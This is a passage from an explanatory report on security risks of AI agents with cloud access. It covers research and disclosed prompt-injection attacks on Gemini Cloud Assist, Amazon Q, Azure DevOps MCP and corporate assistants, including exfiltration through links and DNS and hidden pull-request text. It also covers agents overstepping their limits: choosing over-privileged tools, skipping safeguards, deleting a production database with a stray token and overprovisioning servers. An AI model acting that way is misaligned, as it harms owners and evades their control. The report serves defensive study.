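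ResGate also checks only the opening request. When an authorised engineer asks an agent to investigate an outage, ResGate lets the agent start but does not check the log entries the agent reads later, so it would not stop the attacks in *LogJack*. ResGate's permission list also has no amounts, so a person who is allowed to use GPUs can use any number of them.

A smaller flaw is that the small model's instructions classify GPUs as "energy", while the benchmark classifies them as "material". This did not matter in the tests because every kind of resource had the same rule. A company with different rules for each kind could apply the wrong one.

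### Tools that run up the owner's bill

An outsider can also waste an owner's money while the agent does what the owner asked. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker controls an MCP server that the agent already uses. The server still returns the correct result, but first leads the agent through a long series of unnecessary calls, each requiring a lot of text that the owner pays for.

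The researchers tested the attack on six models with 464 ordinary queries from two public test sets, and counted the tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) that each model wrote. The attack raised the average from a few hundred tokens per query or fewer to more than 57,000 on every model. The largest increase was 658-fold, on Mistral Large, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The attack succeeded and the agent still answered correctly in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and test set.

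Checking the answers would therefore not reveal the problem. The safety monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Those monitors look for harmful content, and this attack contains none. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped the loss, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed.

The figure of 658 depends heavily on the very small starting point and on the use of a simulated agent. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 57,255 tokens cost about 57 cents. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of attack in a real OpenClaw installation with normal billing, using a malicious skill (an installable package of instructions and scripts) instead of a server. The total input the models processed rose 2.7 to 16.4 times.

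The cost of one request rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 19 cents to 80 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A heavier version of the attack raised the cost with Claude to $1.01, but the agent then failed to return the expected result.

The real increases are smaller for two reasons. An ordinary request in OpenClaw already makes the model process 13,000 to 61,000 tokens, largely because the program resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history at each step. The agents also had tools that the simulator lacked, and some wrote short scripts to produce the padding instead of writing it themselves.

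The loss per request is small compared with the cost of stolen keys, but it adds up. An agent that made 10,000 such requests a month on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost its owner about $6,100 extra at the prices Dong and colleagues used.

### Choosing more power than the task needs

In the remaining experiments, nobody instructs the agent to misuse its access or deceives it into doing so. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tests whether agents choose a tool with more authority than a task requires. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three with wider powers. Any of the six can complete the task. For example, to change an employee's manager in the company's records, the agent can use the personnel system's normal form or write directly to the database and bypass the form's checks.

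The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The researchers counted how often a model used a stronger tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Of the eleven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10% of scenarios. Six models exceeded 30%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%.

Scenarios about infrastructure, which include cloud services, produced some of the highest rates of choosing too powerful a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7.1% of them, compared with 2.6% of all scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 14.3%, compared with 9.7% overall, and DeepSeek-v3.2 in 46.4%, compared with 31.8%. There were only 56 infrastructure scenarios, so Claude's 7.1% is four cases.

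Errors prompted most of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An operations agent works mostly when something is broken, so it will encounter such errors more often than an office assistant.

General safety training did not help much. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals rose sharply, but the rate of unnecessary use of stronger tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at this behavior lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

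The benchmark's measure also understates the problem. It stops counting once a model has tried all three ordinary tools, although each would have worked on a second attempt. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and counted every use of a stronger tool:

| Model | Stronger tool before trying all ordinary ones | Stronger tool at any point |
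|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% |

A follow-up experiment added a label to each tool's description, giving its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. Labels with irrelevant information in the same format did not help, so the content mattered. But on most models, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of a stronger tool. With Qwen3.5-397B, they halved early use of stronger tools but reduced use at any point only from 77.2% to 73.0%.

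An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before switching to a stronger one lowered the share of scenarios in which Qwen used unnecessary authority to 39.3%. The share of tasks that Qwen completed without a stronger tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different weakness. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. In a cloud account, that would leave a fault for a person to repair, which is generally the less harmful mistake.

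ToolPrivBench simulates all of its tools, and each scenario puts the stronger powers in separate tools. An owner could withhold those tools if no task ever needs them. AWS's call_aws tool, by contrast, covers the whole API, so the model chooses how much power to use when it fills in the arguments. ToolPrivBench does not test that choice.

### Carrying on without the safeguard

Errors can also occur in the steps that keep a task safe. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 tasks that required a safeguard first. The agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a document and check authorisation before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. The agent had written procedures to follow, but no software enforced them.

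The researchers ran the tasks 756 times. In a third of the runs every service worked, in a third they caused random faults, and in a third they made the safeguard fail temporarily. An attacker could make the safeguard fail without writing any text for the agent, for example by using up a request quota that the scanning service shares with other applications. An ordinary outage would have the same effect.

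Agents went on to lose protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when the safeguard failed, and in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%) with random faults. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the requested task, so an owner who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong.

The larger problem appeared when every service was working. Agents skipped or invalidated the safeguard in 84 of these 251 runs (33.5%), and GPT-4.1 mini accounted for many of these cases. It also worked without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing safeguard. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs under the same conditions.

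A second experiment tested whether clearer information would help, but the wording of the error made no consistent difference across 1,296 runs on four models. In 68 runs, the agent planned to go ahead even after a tool had given it verifiable evidence that the safeguard was not in place. Most of the seven models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

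Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS (unrelated to the Kubernetes tool of that name), enforces the requirement in software instead of leaving it to the procedure. Before allowing an upload, ARGUS checks for valid evidence that someone has scanned the current version of the file, whichever tool the agent is using. Agents lost protection 97 times in the runs without this check and never in the 576 scheduled runs with it. A correctly built check should prevent every such loss, so the result mainly confirms that ARGUS worked as designed. ARGUS covers only the operations that its developers have connected to it.

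Blocking alone often left the work unfinished. When services failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the software only blocked it, and 21 of 33 if the software also explained which requirements remained and how to meet them.

### Insecure settings in model-written Terraform

Agents also create risk when they build insecure infrastructure. An insecure setting in a Terraform file takes effect as soon as someone applies the file. In the intrusion Sysdig reported, the credentials came from storage buckets the victim had left public.

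*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested how well three large commercial models and four smaller open ones wrote Terraform for 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. The prompts either didn't mention security, gave general security advice, or listed in detail the checks that the file had to pass. With each type of prompt, each model attempted every task five times with an example to copy and five times without one, for 3,570 attempts in all.

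Two automatic scanners then examined the files that were valid Terraform. Checkov tests compliance with a long list of AWS policies, and a file passed only if it met every one. Trivy looks for problems of medium severity or worse. When the prompt did not mention security, none of the files from the three large models passed Checkov, and only 11 of about 380 passed Trivy. Detailed instructions produced very different results:

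| Model | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 16.4% |

Models that could write valid Terraform did not necessarily write secure Terraform. WizardCoder 33B, an open model, produced valid files in 77.8% of attempts, but none of those files passed the security scanner Checkov. GPT-5.4 did worse on Trivy, another scanner, with detailed instructions than with general advice, because it attempted more complicated designs that Trivy penalised. Letting the models revise their files once using the scanners' findings improved some measures. For example, GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% over all its files to 61.4% over the revised ones.

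A file can fail a Checkov test without exposing data. The two most common failures were missing event notifications for storage buckets and missing copies of data in a second region, and neither omission gives an outsider access. The study's tasks also leave out IAM policies, which AWS says coding agents tend to write far too broadly.

Vargas and colleagues also did not compare the models with engineers, who write insecure files too. Shaw (2026) made that comparison in *Compared to What?* by running three scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model configurations and on 634 human-written templates. Small files have more findings per resource than large ones, whoever writes them, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Every configuration produced between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human templates.

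Part of that gap came from the 52 of 100 tasks whose prompts asked for an insecure setup, such as a server with remote login open to the internet. In those tasks, the model could produce a finding just by following instructions. Without those tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate.

Only 15 tasks had no instructions about security, and these are the ones that would show a model's own habits. Shaw calculated a ratio of 4.0 for them, while an outside audit that sorted the tasks differently found 2.5. The human templates came from three public collections that include reference examples, which may be tidier than the files busy companies write for themselves.

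The gap was widest for the simplest requests. For files that define a single resource, the models had 4.9 times as many findings as people did, and the ratio rose to 5.45 when Shaw left out the prompts that asked for an insecure setup. For files with 20 or more resources, the ratio was 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

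## Flaws that security researchers found in commercial cloud assistants

The agents in those experiments mostly ran in test systems that the researchers had built. Security researchers also attack the assistants that cloud providers sell, usually using their own accounts in place of a victim's. They normally report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish it after the vendor has had time to respond.

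A published flaw is firm evidence that a product customers were using could have been exploited to cause harm, but not of how often attackers exploited it. A list of flaws also can't show how often attempted attacks succeed, because researchers seldom publish the ones that failed. Most of these researchers sell security products or testing, so they have a reason to describe the worst that a flaw might have allowed, while vendors have a reason to play it down. It therefore helps to compare the two accounts, and to separate what a researcher demonstrated from what the researcher only called possible.

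Some of the flaws let planted or deceptive text steer the model, some come from default settings that give agents too many permissions, and some come from ordinary software that fails to check who is calling and what they are allowed to do. Excessive permissions and missing checks exist whether or not anyone deceives a model, but they determine how much harm a deceived model can do.

### Text that steered the assistant

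Gemini Cloud Assist explains log entries and answers questions about them. Tenable, a security company, found that a stranger could give the assistant instructions through a log entry. Web applications often log the description that a visitor's browser sends of itself, which the visitor controls. In the test described in Tenable's *The Trifecta*, the researchers sent a request to a mock victim's application with instructions in that description. When they asked the assistant about the log, its summary contained their message and a phishing link, which could lead a user to a fake login page.

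The attacker did not need an account with the victim, as long as the victim had an application open to the internet. A general question about why some users were having trouble could lead the assistant to the poisoned entry, even if the victim had not selected it. The console also shortened the text it had passed to the assistant, so the victim could not see the instructions without expanding the details.

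Tenable demonstrated only the phishing link, but it also described a worse attack, in which the instructions would make the assistant search the account for publicly exposed resources or mistakes in IAM settings and put the results into a link. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because the assistant had permission to query the account's inventory, but it published no test. Either attack would require the victim to click the link. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw medium, which fits the phishing link better than the search of the account.

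Tenable told Google about the flaw on December 19, 2024, and Google reported a fix 76 days later, on March 5, 2025. Log summaries now show a link's address as plain text instead of a clickable link. This blocks the method Tenable had used to get data out, but the assistant still has to read logs that contain text written by outsiders. Tenable reported no misuse. In Shah's later LogJack tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro often ran planted commands, which suggests that the weakness in the underlying model remained.

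Blocking one way to extract data from an assistant can leave others open. Google had already restricted links in its general-purpose Gemini assistant when Tenable found another method. The researchers had the assistant fetch a web page from their own server and include the user's saved information in the address, which sent the data to that server. Google has since blocked this method too, but any cloud agent with a tool for fetching web pages could leak data the same way.

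AWS has dealt with similar flaws by making the agent ask for approval first. Amazon Q's plugins for programmers used to run some commands without approval, including commands that search files, print text or test a network connection. Embrace The Red, a security research blog, reported that planted instructions could use such commands to run an attacker's code or to leak secrets through DNS lookups, the requests that find a website's network address. Invisible characters could disguise some of the commands. In the Kiro editor, planted instructions could do the same through settings files.

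AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes the conditions for each attack. For Amazon Q, the developer had to have an open chat session and ask the agent to read a malicious file, or accept a suggestion influenced by planted text. Developers who work with public code do these things every day. For Kiro, the attacker needed access to the local system, which is a much harder condition to meet.

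AWS released the fixes between July 17 and August 1, 2025, and each one added a request for confirmation. In Kiro, the request appears only in Supervised mode, so the update does not protect people who use the alternative, Autopilot. Confirmation also helps only if people read what they are approving. The bulletin mentions no misuse of these flaws, which are separate from the wiping prompt that shipped inside Amazon Q in 2025.

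Microsoft publishes an MCP server that lets agents work in Azure DevOps, its service for storing code and running pipelines, with their users' permissions. When the server returned a wiki page or a build log, it marked the text as outside content to help the model tell data from instructions, a technique Microsoft calls spotlighting. Manifold Security, which sells protection for agents, found that the server did not mark the description of a pull request (a proposed change to the code), which outsiders can also write.

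According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026), Manifold staged an attack by a contributor with access to only one project. The contributor's pull request contained text that the web page did not display but an AI agent received. When a reviewer asked the agent to examine the pull request, the agent started a pipeline in another project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted its contents where the contributor could read them. The reviewer had permission for all of these actions.

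Manifold got the same result with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code. But the attack works only if the agent is allowed to run its tools without asking and the reviewer has more access than the contributor, which Manifold considers normal. The gap was still in the server's source code on July 21, 2026. Manifold's test showed that Microsoft had not applied spotlighting there, but not whether spotlighting would have stopped the attack.

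In August 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) disclosed a flaw in an MCP server for message brokers, which are programs that pass messages between applications. The tool for connecting to a broker did not properly restrict which address it would connect to, so planted text could make an agent send the broker's credentials to an attacker's machine. AWS fixed the server and advised customers to replace their credentials. It told anyone who could not update yet to turn off automatic approval for the connection tools and to check that each address matched the format of a genuine AWS address.

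The agent was meant to have access to a tool for connecting to brokers, but no per-call authorization checked where each connection went. Ordinary software can make the comparison that AWS asked its customers to make by eye, without judging whether any text is hostile.

Mandiant, which companies hire to test their defences, attacked a company's internal assistant by talking to it. The assistant managed the company's code repositories and release pipelines. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which cites Mandiant's September report (2026), the testers got the assistant to treat their requests as part of an authorised security test and gave it an access token for their own GitHub repository. The assistant then copied sensitive private repositories to the testers' account.

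GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, so the company's network controls let the copies through. The list recorded which sites the assistant could reach but not which accounts on them belonged to the company. The assistant used its own permission to read the code and the testers' token to write to the outside repository. Narrowing the company's own GitHub permissions would have limited what the assistant could read, but it would not have stopped the assistant from writing to the testers' repository.

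The account of the exercise covers one unnamed company and omits the number of failed attempts. The company had set up the assistant for its own staff, so the exercise did not reveal a flaw in a vendor's product. A Mandiant executive described similar cases from several engagements, in which testers tricked their way in and then relied on the client's AI for the next steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*. In some environments, an attacker could also change the sensitivity ratings of data in a company's own systems, which bypassed tools meant to stop leaks.

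### Default permissions that reach across an account

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents. Customers can set up an agent with its starter toolkit, a command-line program that creates a place for the agent to run, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its container image (the packaged copy of its software) and an IAM role. Unit 42 found that the roles the toolkit created had permissions covering whole classes of resources across the account, not just the new agent's own.

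An agent with such a role could download any container image in the account's registry, including those of other agents and unrelated programs. It could read and alter other agents' memories and start any other agent. It could also use every code interpreter (a tool that runs code for agents). Interpreters have their own roles, so an agent with few rights could act through an interpreter that had more. Unit 42 called the combination "Agent God Mode".

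To read another agent's memory, an intruder needed to know the memory's identifier. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download a second agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. Its report documents these steps, while its claims about interpreters and about starting other agents rest on the permissions written in the policies. Those permissions are good evidence because the policies determine what IAM allows, but how much an intruder would gain depends on what the other agents and interpreters in a given account can do.

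All of this assumes the intruder already controls one agent. The intruder could gain that control through planted text or a flaw in the agent's own code. The broad role matters equally in either case, because it gives whoever controls one agent access to the rest.

The cost of a shared role grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each holding records whose loss would cost $100,000, and each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. If every role reaches only its own agent's records, the expected annual loss is

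20 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $20,000.

If every role reaches all the records, a single compromise exposes $2 million. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18.2%, so the expected loss is about

0.182 × $2,000,000 = $364,000.

The agents are no easier to compromise in the second case, but the expected loss is 18 times as high.

Unit 42 reported the problem on November 17, 2025. AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes", and told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 does not mention any change to the roles or any misuse of them.

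AWS's position is defensible, because the toolkit exists to get a first agent running and customers can write narrower roles. But people who use a tool to avoid writing IAM policies are probably the least likely to write them later. Unit 42's parent company sells a product for detecting over-privileged agents, which gives it an interest in the finding, but AWS's own statement supports the finding.

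### Ordinary errors in authentication and authorization

Some flaws in AI assistants would be flaws in any software. Wiz, a cloud security company, found one in the Amazon Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code (CVE-2026-12957). A project folder could contain a file listing MCP servers to run on the developer's computer, and the extension started whatever programs the file listed, without involving the language model. Those programs inherited the developer's whole working environment, which for cloud developers typically includes live AWS credentials. An attacker only had to get a developer to open a malicious project with Amazon Q active.

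Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a test in which the planted program used the developer's active AWS session to look up which identity the session belonged to. Wiz also listed steps a thief might take next, such as creating hidden IAM users, but did not demonstrate them. Those steps are realistic, since the intruder Sysdig described needed only eight minutes to get from stolen credentials to administrator rights.

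Wiz and AWS disagree about whether the developer had to trust the folder first. Wiz wrote that Amazon Q asked for no consent and did not check whether the developer trusted the folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the user had to trust the workspace when prompted, and The Hacker News (2026) includes the same step. If AWS is right, the attack needed one more click, which is a weak barrier because the developer had just downloaded the project to work on it. Trusting a folder of code is also not the same as agreeing to run programs with one's cloud credentials.

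Wiz reported the flaw on April 20, 2026, and AWS deployed a fix on May 12, before either published it in June. Amazon Q now prompts the developer before starting a server defined in a project file. Most installations received the update automatically. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026) lists the severity as 8.5 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 under CVSS 3. Neither Wiz nor AWS reported any misuse. AWS's bulletin also covers a related flaw that let a link inside a project lead to files outside the folder the developer had trusted.

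Researchers have found similar automatic execution in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. Wiz also lists flaws of this type from before Amazon Q existed, in Visual Studio Code itself in 2020 and in another of its extensions in 2021. AI assistants did not create this type of error, but they make it more dangerous because developers run them on machines that are signed in to cloud accounts.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has had two flaws in its checks on users. The first, CVE-2026-32173, let outsiders watch other customers' sessions because the agent's gateway did not authenticate callers properly. They could read the agent's messages directly, without planting text to make the agent send its data out.

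Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale and listed it as not exploited, according to STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026). Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also knew of no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate an attack. The absence of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because reading another customer's session changes nothing in that customer's account and would leave the customer little evidence to find.

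The second flaw, CVE-2026-62830, became public on August 6, 2026. The agent lacked an authorization check, so a signed-in user with limited rights could gain greater ones. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) scores it 9.9 out of 10, and it would score 10 if the attack did not require signing in first. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) lists an official fix and describes the exploit code as unproven, meaning that no working attack was public, though someone could still have had one privately.

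Microsoft describes the flaw publicly in one sentence, without specifying which rights an intruder could gain. The agent's identity starts with read access only, so the actual damage would depend on what access each customer had added, whereas the score is based on high damage to everything.

Tool servers can have the same kind of flaw. GCVE, a public database of flaws, lists a server-side request forgery in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server Tools (CVE-2026-26118) that allowed an attacker to gain extra privileges. In this type of flaw, which is familiar from web applications, an attacker makes a server send requests that the attacker chooses.

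### How ordinary errors extend a manipulated model's reach

The table compares what an attacker needed in five of these cases and whose authority the attack exposed.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Authority within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Text in a log, and a user who asked about it and clicked a link | That of the person using the assistant |
| Azure DevOps MCP server | Text in a pull request, and an agent that ran tools without asking | The reviewer's, across projects |
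| AgentCore default roles | Control of one agent, by any means | The agent's own role, plus those of the interpreters and agents it could use |
| Amazon Q extension (2026) | A developer who opened a malicious project | Whatever the developer's live credentials allowed |
| Azure SRE Agent (second flaw) | A sign-in with limited rights | Not specified by Microsoft; possibly all that the customer had given the agent |

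Only the attacks on Gemini Cloud Assist and the Azure DevOps server depended on a model following instructions in text it read. Even in those attacks, the user's permissions limited the harm. If the reviewer in Manifold's test had been able to open only the contributor's project, the contributor could not have used the hidden text to get anything from other projects.

The types of flaw can also combine. In one assessment described in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), an ordinary permission error let the testers store instructions in another user's profile. The agent then emailed that user's private data to the testers at every login. The testers needed the permission error to put their text in front of the agent, and the agent's ability to send email made that text far more useful to them.

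Another of Mandiant's cases looks like the Gemini flaw. A company's chatbot cleaned visitors' text before showing it in a conversation, but when the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the application's log, a browser program on the company's side loaded the original text. This gave the testers access to other cloud resources that the application used. The planted text attacked the browser, so training the model to ignore hostile instructions would not necessarily have prevented it.

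Mandiant concludes that the most pressing problems in companies' AI systems are rarely specific to AI. It describes a client whose leaders worried about theft of their model, although their application used another company's model. Mandiant's clients are not a random sample, and its testers look for familiar weaknesses as well as new ones. But its conclusion fits both publicly known flaws in Azure SRE Agent, which were failures to check the user.

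Some of these flaws can be fixed more completely than others. A vendor can fully fix an authentication error, because a correct check rejects every caller without a valid identity. An owner can narrow a role and know exactly which actions IAM will then refuse. The fixes that Google and AWS announced for planted text are less complete. They block a route for sending data out or add an approval step, but the model may still follow instructions that an outsider plants.

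## Incidents with deployed agents

Researchers found the flaws in commercial assistants by looking for them, whereas the seven incidents below happened without the owner staging them. Such incidents are the most direct evidence that agents with cloud access cause real losses, but the people who describe them seldom publish enough for others to check the cause. Outsiders caused two of the seven, and in the other five an agent did the damage with no known attacker.

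### Two attacks

In July 2025, AWS distributed a version of its Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code that contained an outsider's prompt telling the assistant to wipe the user's cloud resources, including storage buckets, servers and IAM users. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an automated build service held a token with overly broad permissions for GitHub, which hosts the extension's source code. The outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

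The code contained a syntax error and never ran. AWS reports no changes to customers' environments. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to stop using 1.84.0 and any copies derived from it, because they still contained the inert code.

A mistake in the attacker's code, rather than a security control, prevented the damage. If the code had worked, the harm to each developer would have depended on whether the model followed the prompt, whether the assistant asked for approval and what the developer's stored credentials allowed. But the attack could have reached far more people than a poisoned log, which affects only the agents that read it. Every installation of 1.84.0 received the same prompt, so failures would have been highly correlated.

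In the second attack, in March 2026, an outsider stole a secret by asking an agent for it. A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, was running agents on a personal AWS server (METR, 2026). The researcher had built a dashboard for it, largely by prompting an AI, that was meant to be reachable only through a Google sign-in. A flaw made the dashboard fail open, meaning that it silently let everyone in when the sign-in check stopped working, and it stayed open to the internet for several days.

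METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching newly registered websites for names related to AI agents. The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its key for a model provider, and also added an SSH key for logging in to the server remotely. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

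The key gave access only to publicly available models, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data. METR and an outside security consultant found no compromise beyond that one key. But the key had no spending limit, and METR could not set one. Heavy use was hard to notice because METR routinely runs large experiments and its staff were used to seeing errors about usage limits. The theft ended when staff realised that the increase in usage did not come from any evaluation. They then stopped the server and replaced every credential on it.

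In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, agents rarely gave up a resource when an attacker asked for it directly. METR's case is compatible with that result, because METR does not identify the model or report how many times the attacker asked.

Keeping the key where the agent could not read it would have prevented this disclosure, though a visitor could still have spent METR's credits by giving the agents work.

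### Deletions nobody asked for

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, described the event a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential did not match. It searched for another credential and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent one request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, to delete a storage volume.

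The volume held the production data. Crane reports that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, car rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings were no longer in the system. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

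Crane had used one of the strongest models then available, and both the project's rules and Cursor's own instructions required the agent to avoid destructive actions that nobody had requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weaker evidence than the deletion request itself, because a model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, whether or not it reflects what caused the action. The sequence of events resembles the experiments on unnecessary privileges, in which errors often preceded the use of a stronger tool.

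Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirmed the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent used a valid token, and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately and irreversibly. Users who deleted a volume from the web dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, and Railway has since given API users the same window. It also delays the deletion of backups.

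Railway recovered the database. It keeps offsite copies of customers' data for disasters, and according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, ABC, April 30, 2026) reported that Crane and Railway both said the data was back. The incident therefore caused disruption and emergency work, but not the permanent loss of three months of records. Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views by that date, was written before the recovery.

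Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on whether PocketOS could have used a token with narrower permissions. Crane had created PocketOS's token only to manage web domains and wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and that this one covered the entire account. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

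Railway's narrower tokens limit where their holder can act, but Abdelwahab does not describe an ordinary token that can manage only domains. A token confined to the production project might still have allowed the deletion. Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server instead, where the customer selects projects and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because a fixed list of tools does not by itself check what the model asks each tool to do.

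The new undo window limits the damage from a deletion only if somebody notices within 48 hours. It does not make deletions less likely, and it does nothing about data that an agent has sent out of the account.

In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the Kiro coding tool make changes to the company's systems, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, which summarises the newspaper's earlier reporting. The deletion caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to calculate their cloud costs. In remarks quoted by The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

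Amazon responded in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and not AI. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because the role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro's output triggered the deletion. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have caused the same outage. However, its reply does not address the reported decision to delete and recreate the environment, and Amazon has an interest in blaming the role because it sells Kiro. Amazon told The Decoder's sources that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common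 with AI tools, but published no figures.

The newspaper's sources also described a second outage. Amazon first said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident took place elsewhere in Amazon, but neither includes enough detail to establish what happened.

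### Agents that ran up bills

Mandiant describes an accounting agent that entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. Help Net Security reports that the loop produced about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions that were under way. Budget alerts can lag by hours, so one would probably have arrived after the loop had ended. A limit of 1,000 calls an hour would have held the cost to about $3,300, assuming that the calls cost roughly the same. The company is anonymous, and the published summary does not explain what started or ended the loop.

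*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes a May 2026 case that directly involved provisioning, from the perspective of the people the agent approached. DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. On May 9, an agent asked to join, writing that its user wanted an index of the network and that it had a deadline because its AWS key would expire the following week.

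The operator had given the agent full access to AWS, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The agent launched five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and functions, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. Most of DN42's members run small rented servers, and they estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent also applied its infrastructure template repeatedly, duplicating everything in it.

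The operator shut the agent down after about a day, when they saw a $6,531.30 card charge. The members estimated that this would have paid for a suitable server for more than a century. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. In chat logs that InfoQ cites, the operator concluded that the next attempt needed a better agent. A better model might well have picked a smaller server, but a policy against large machine types would have blocked the launch regardless of which model requested it.

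Strangers may have added to that bill. Lan Tian's post has sections titled "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (AWS charges for egress traffic, which is data leaving the cloud). However, the agent itself seems to have chosen the size of the servers, and the operator had asked for the scan.

### Mining during training

ROME is a model developed at Alibaba for coding and other agent tasks. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report on ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers early one morning during this training. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

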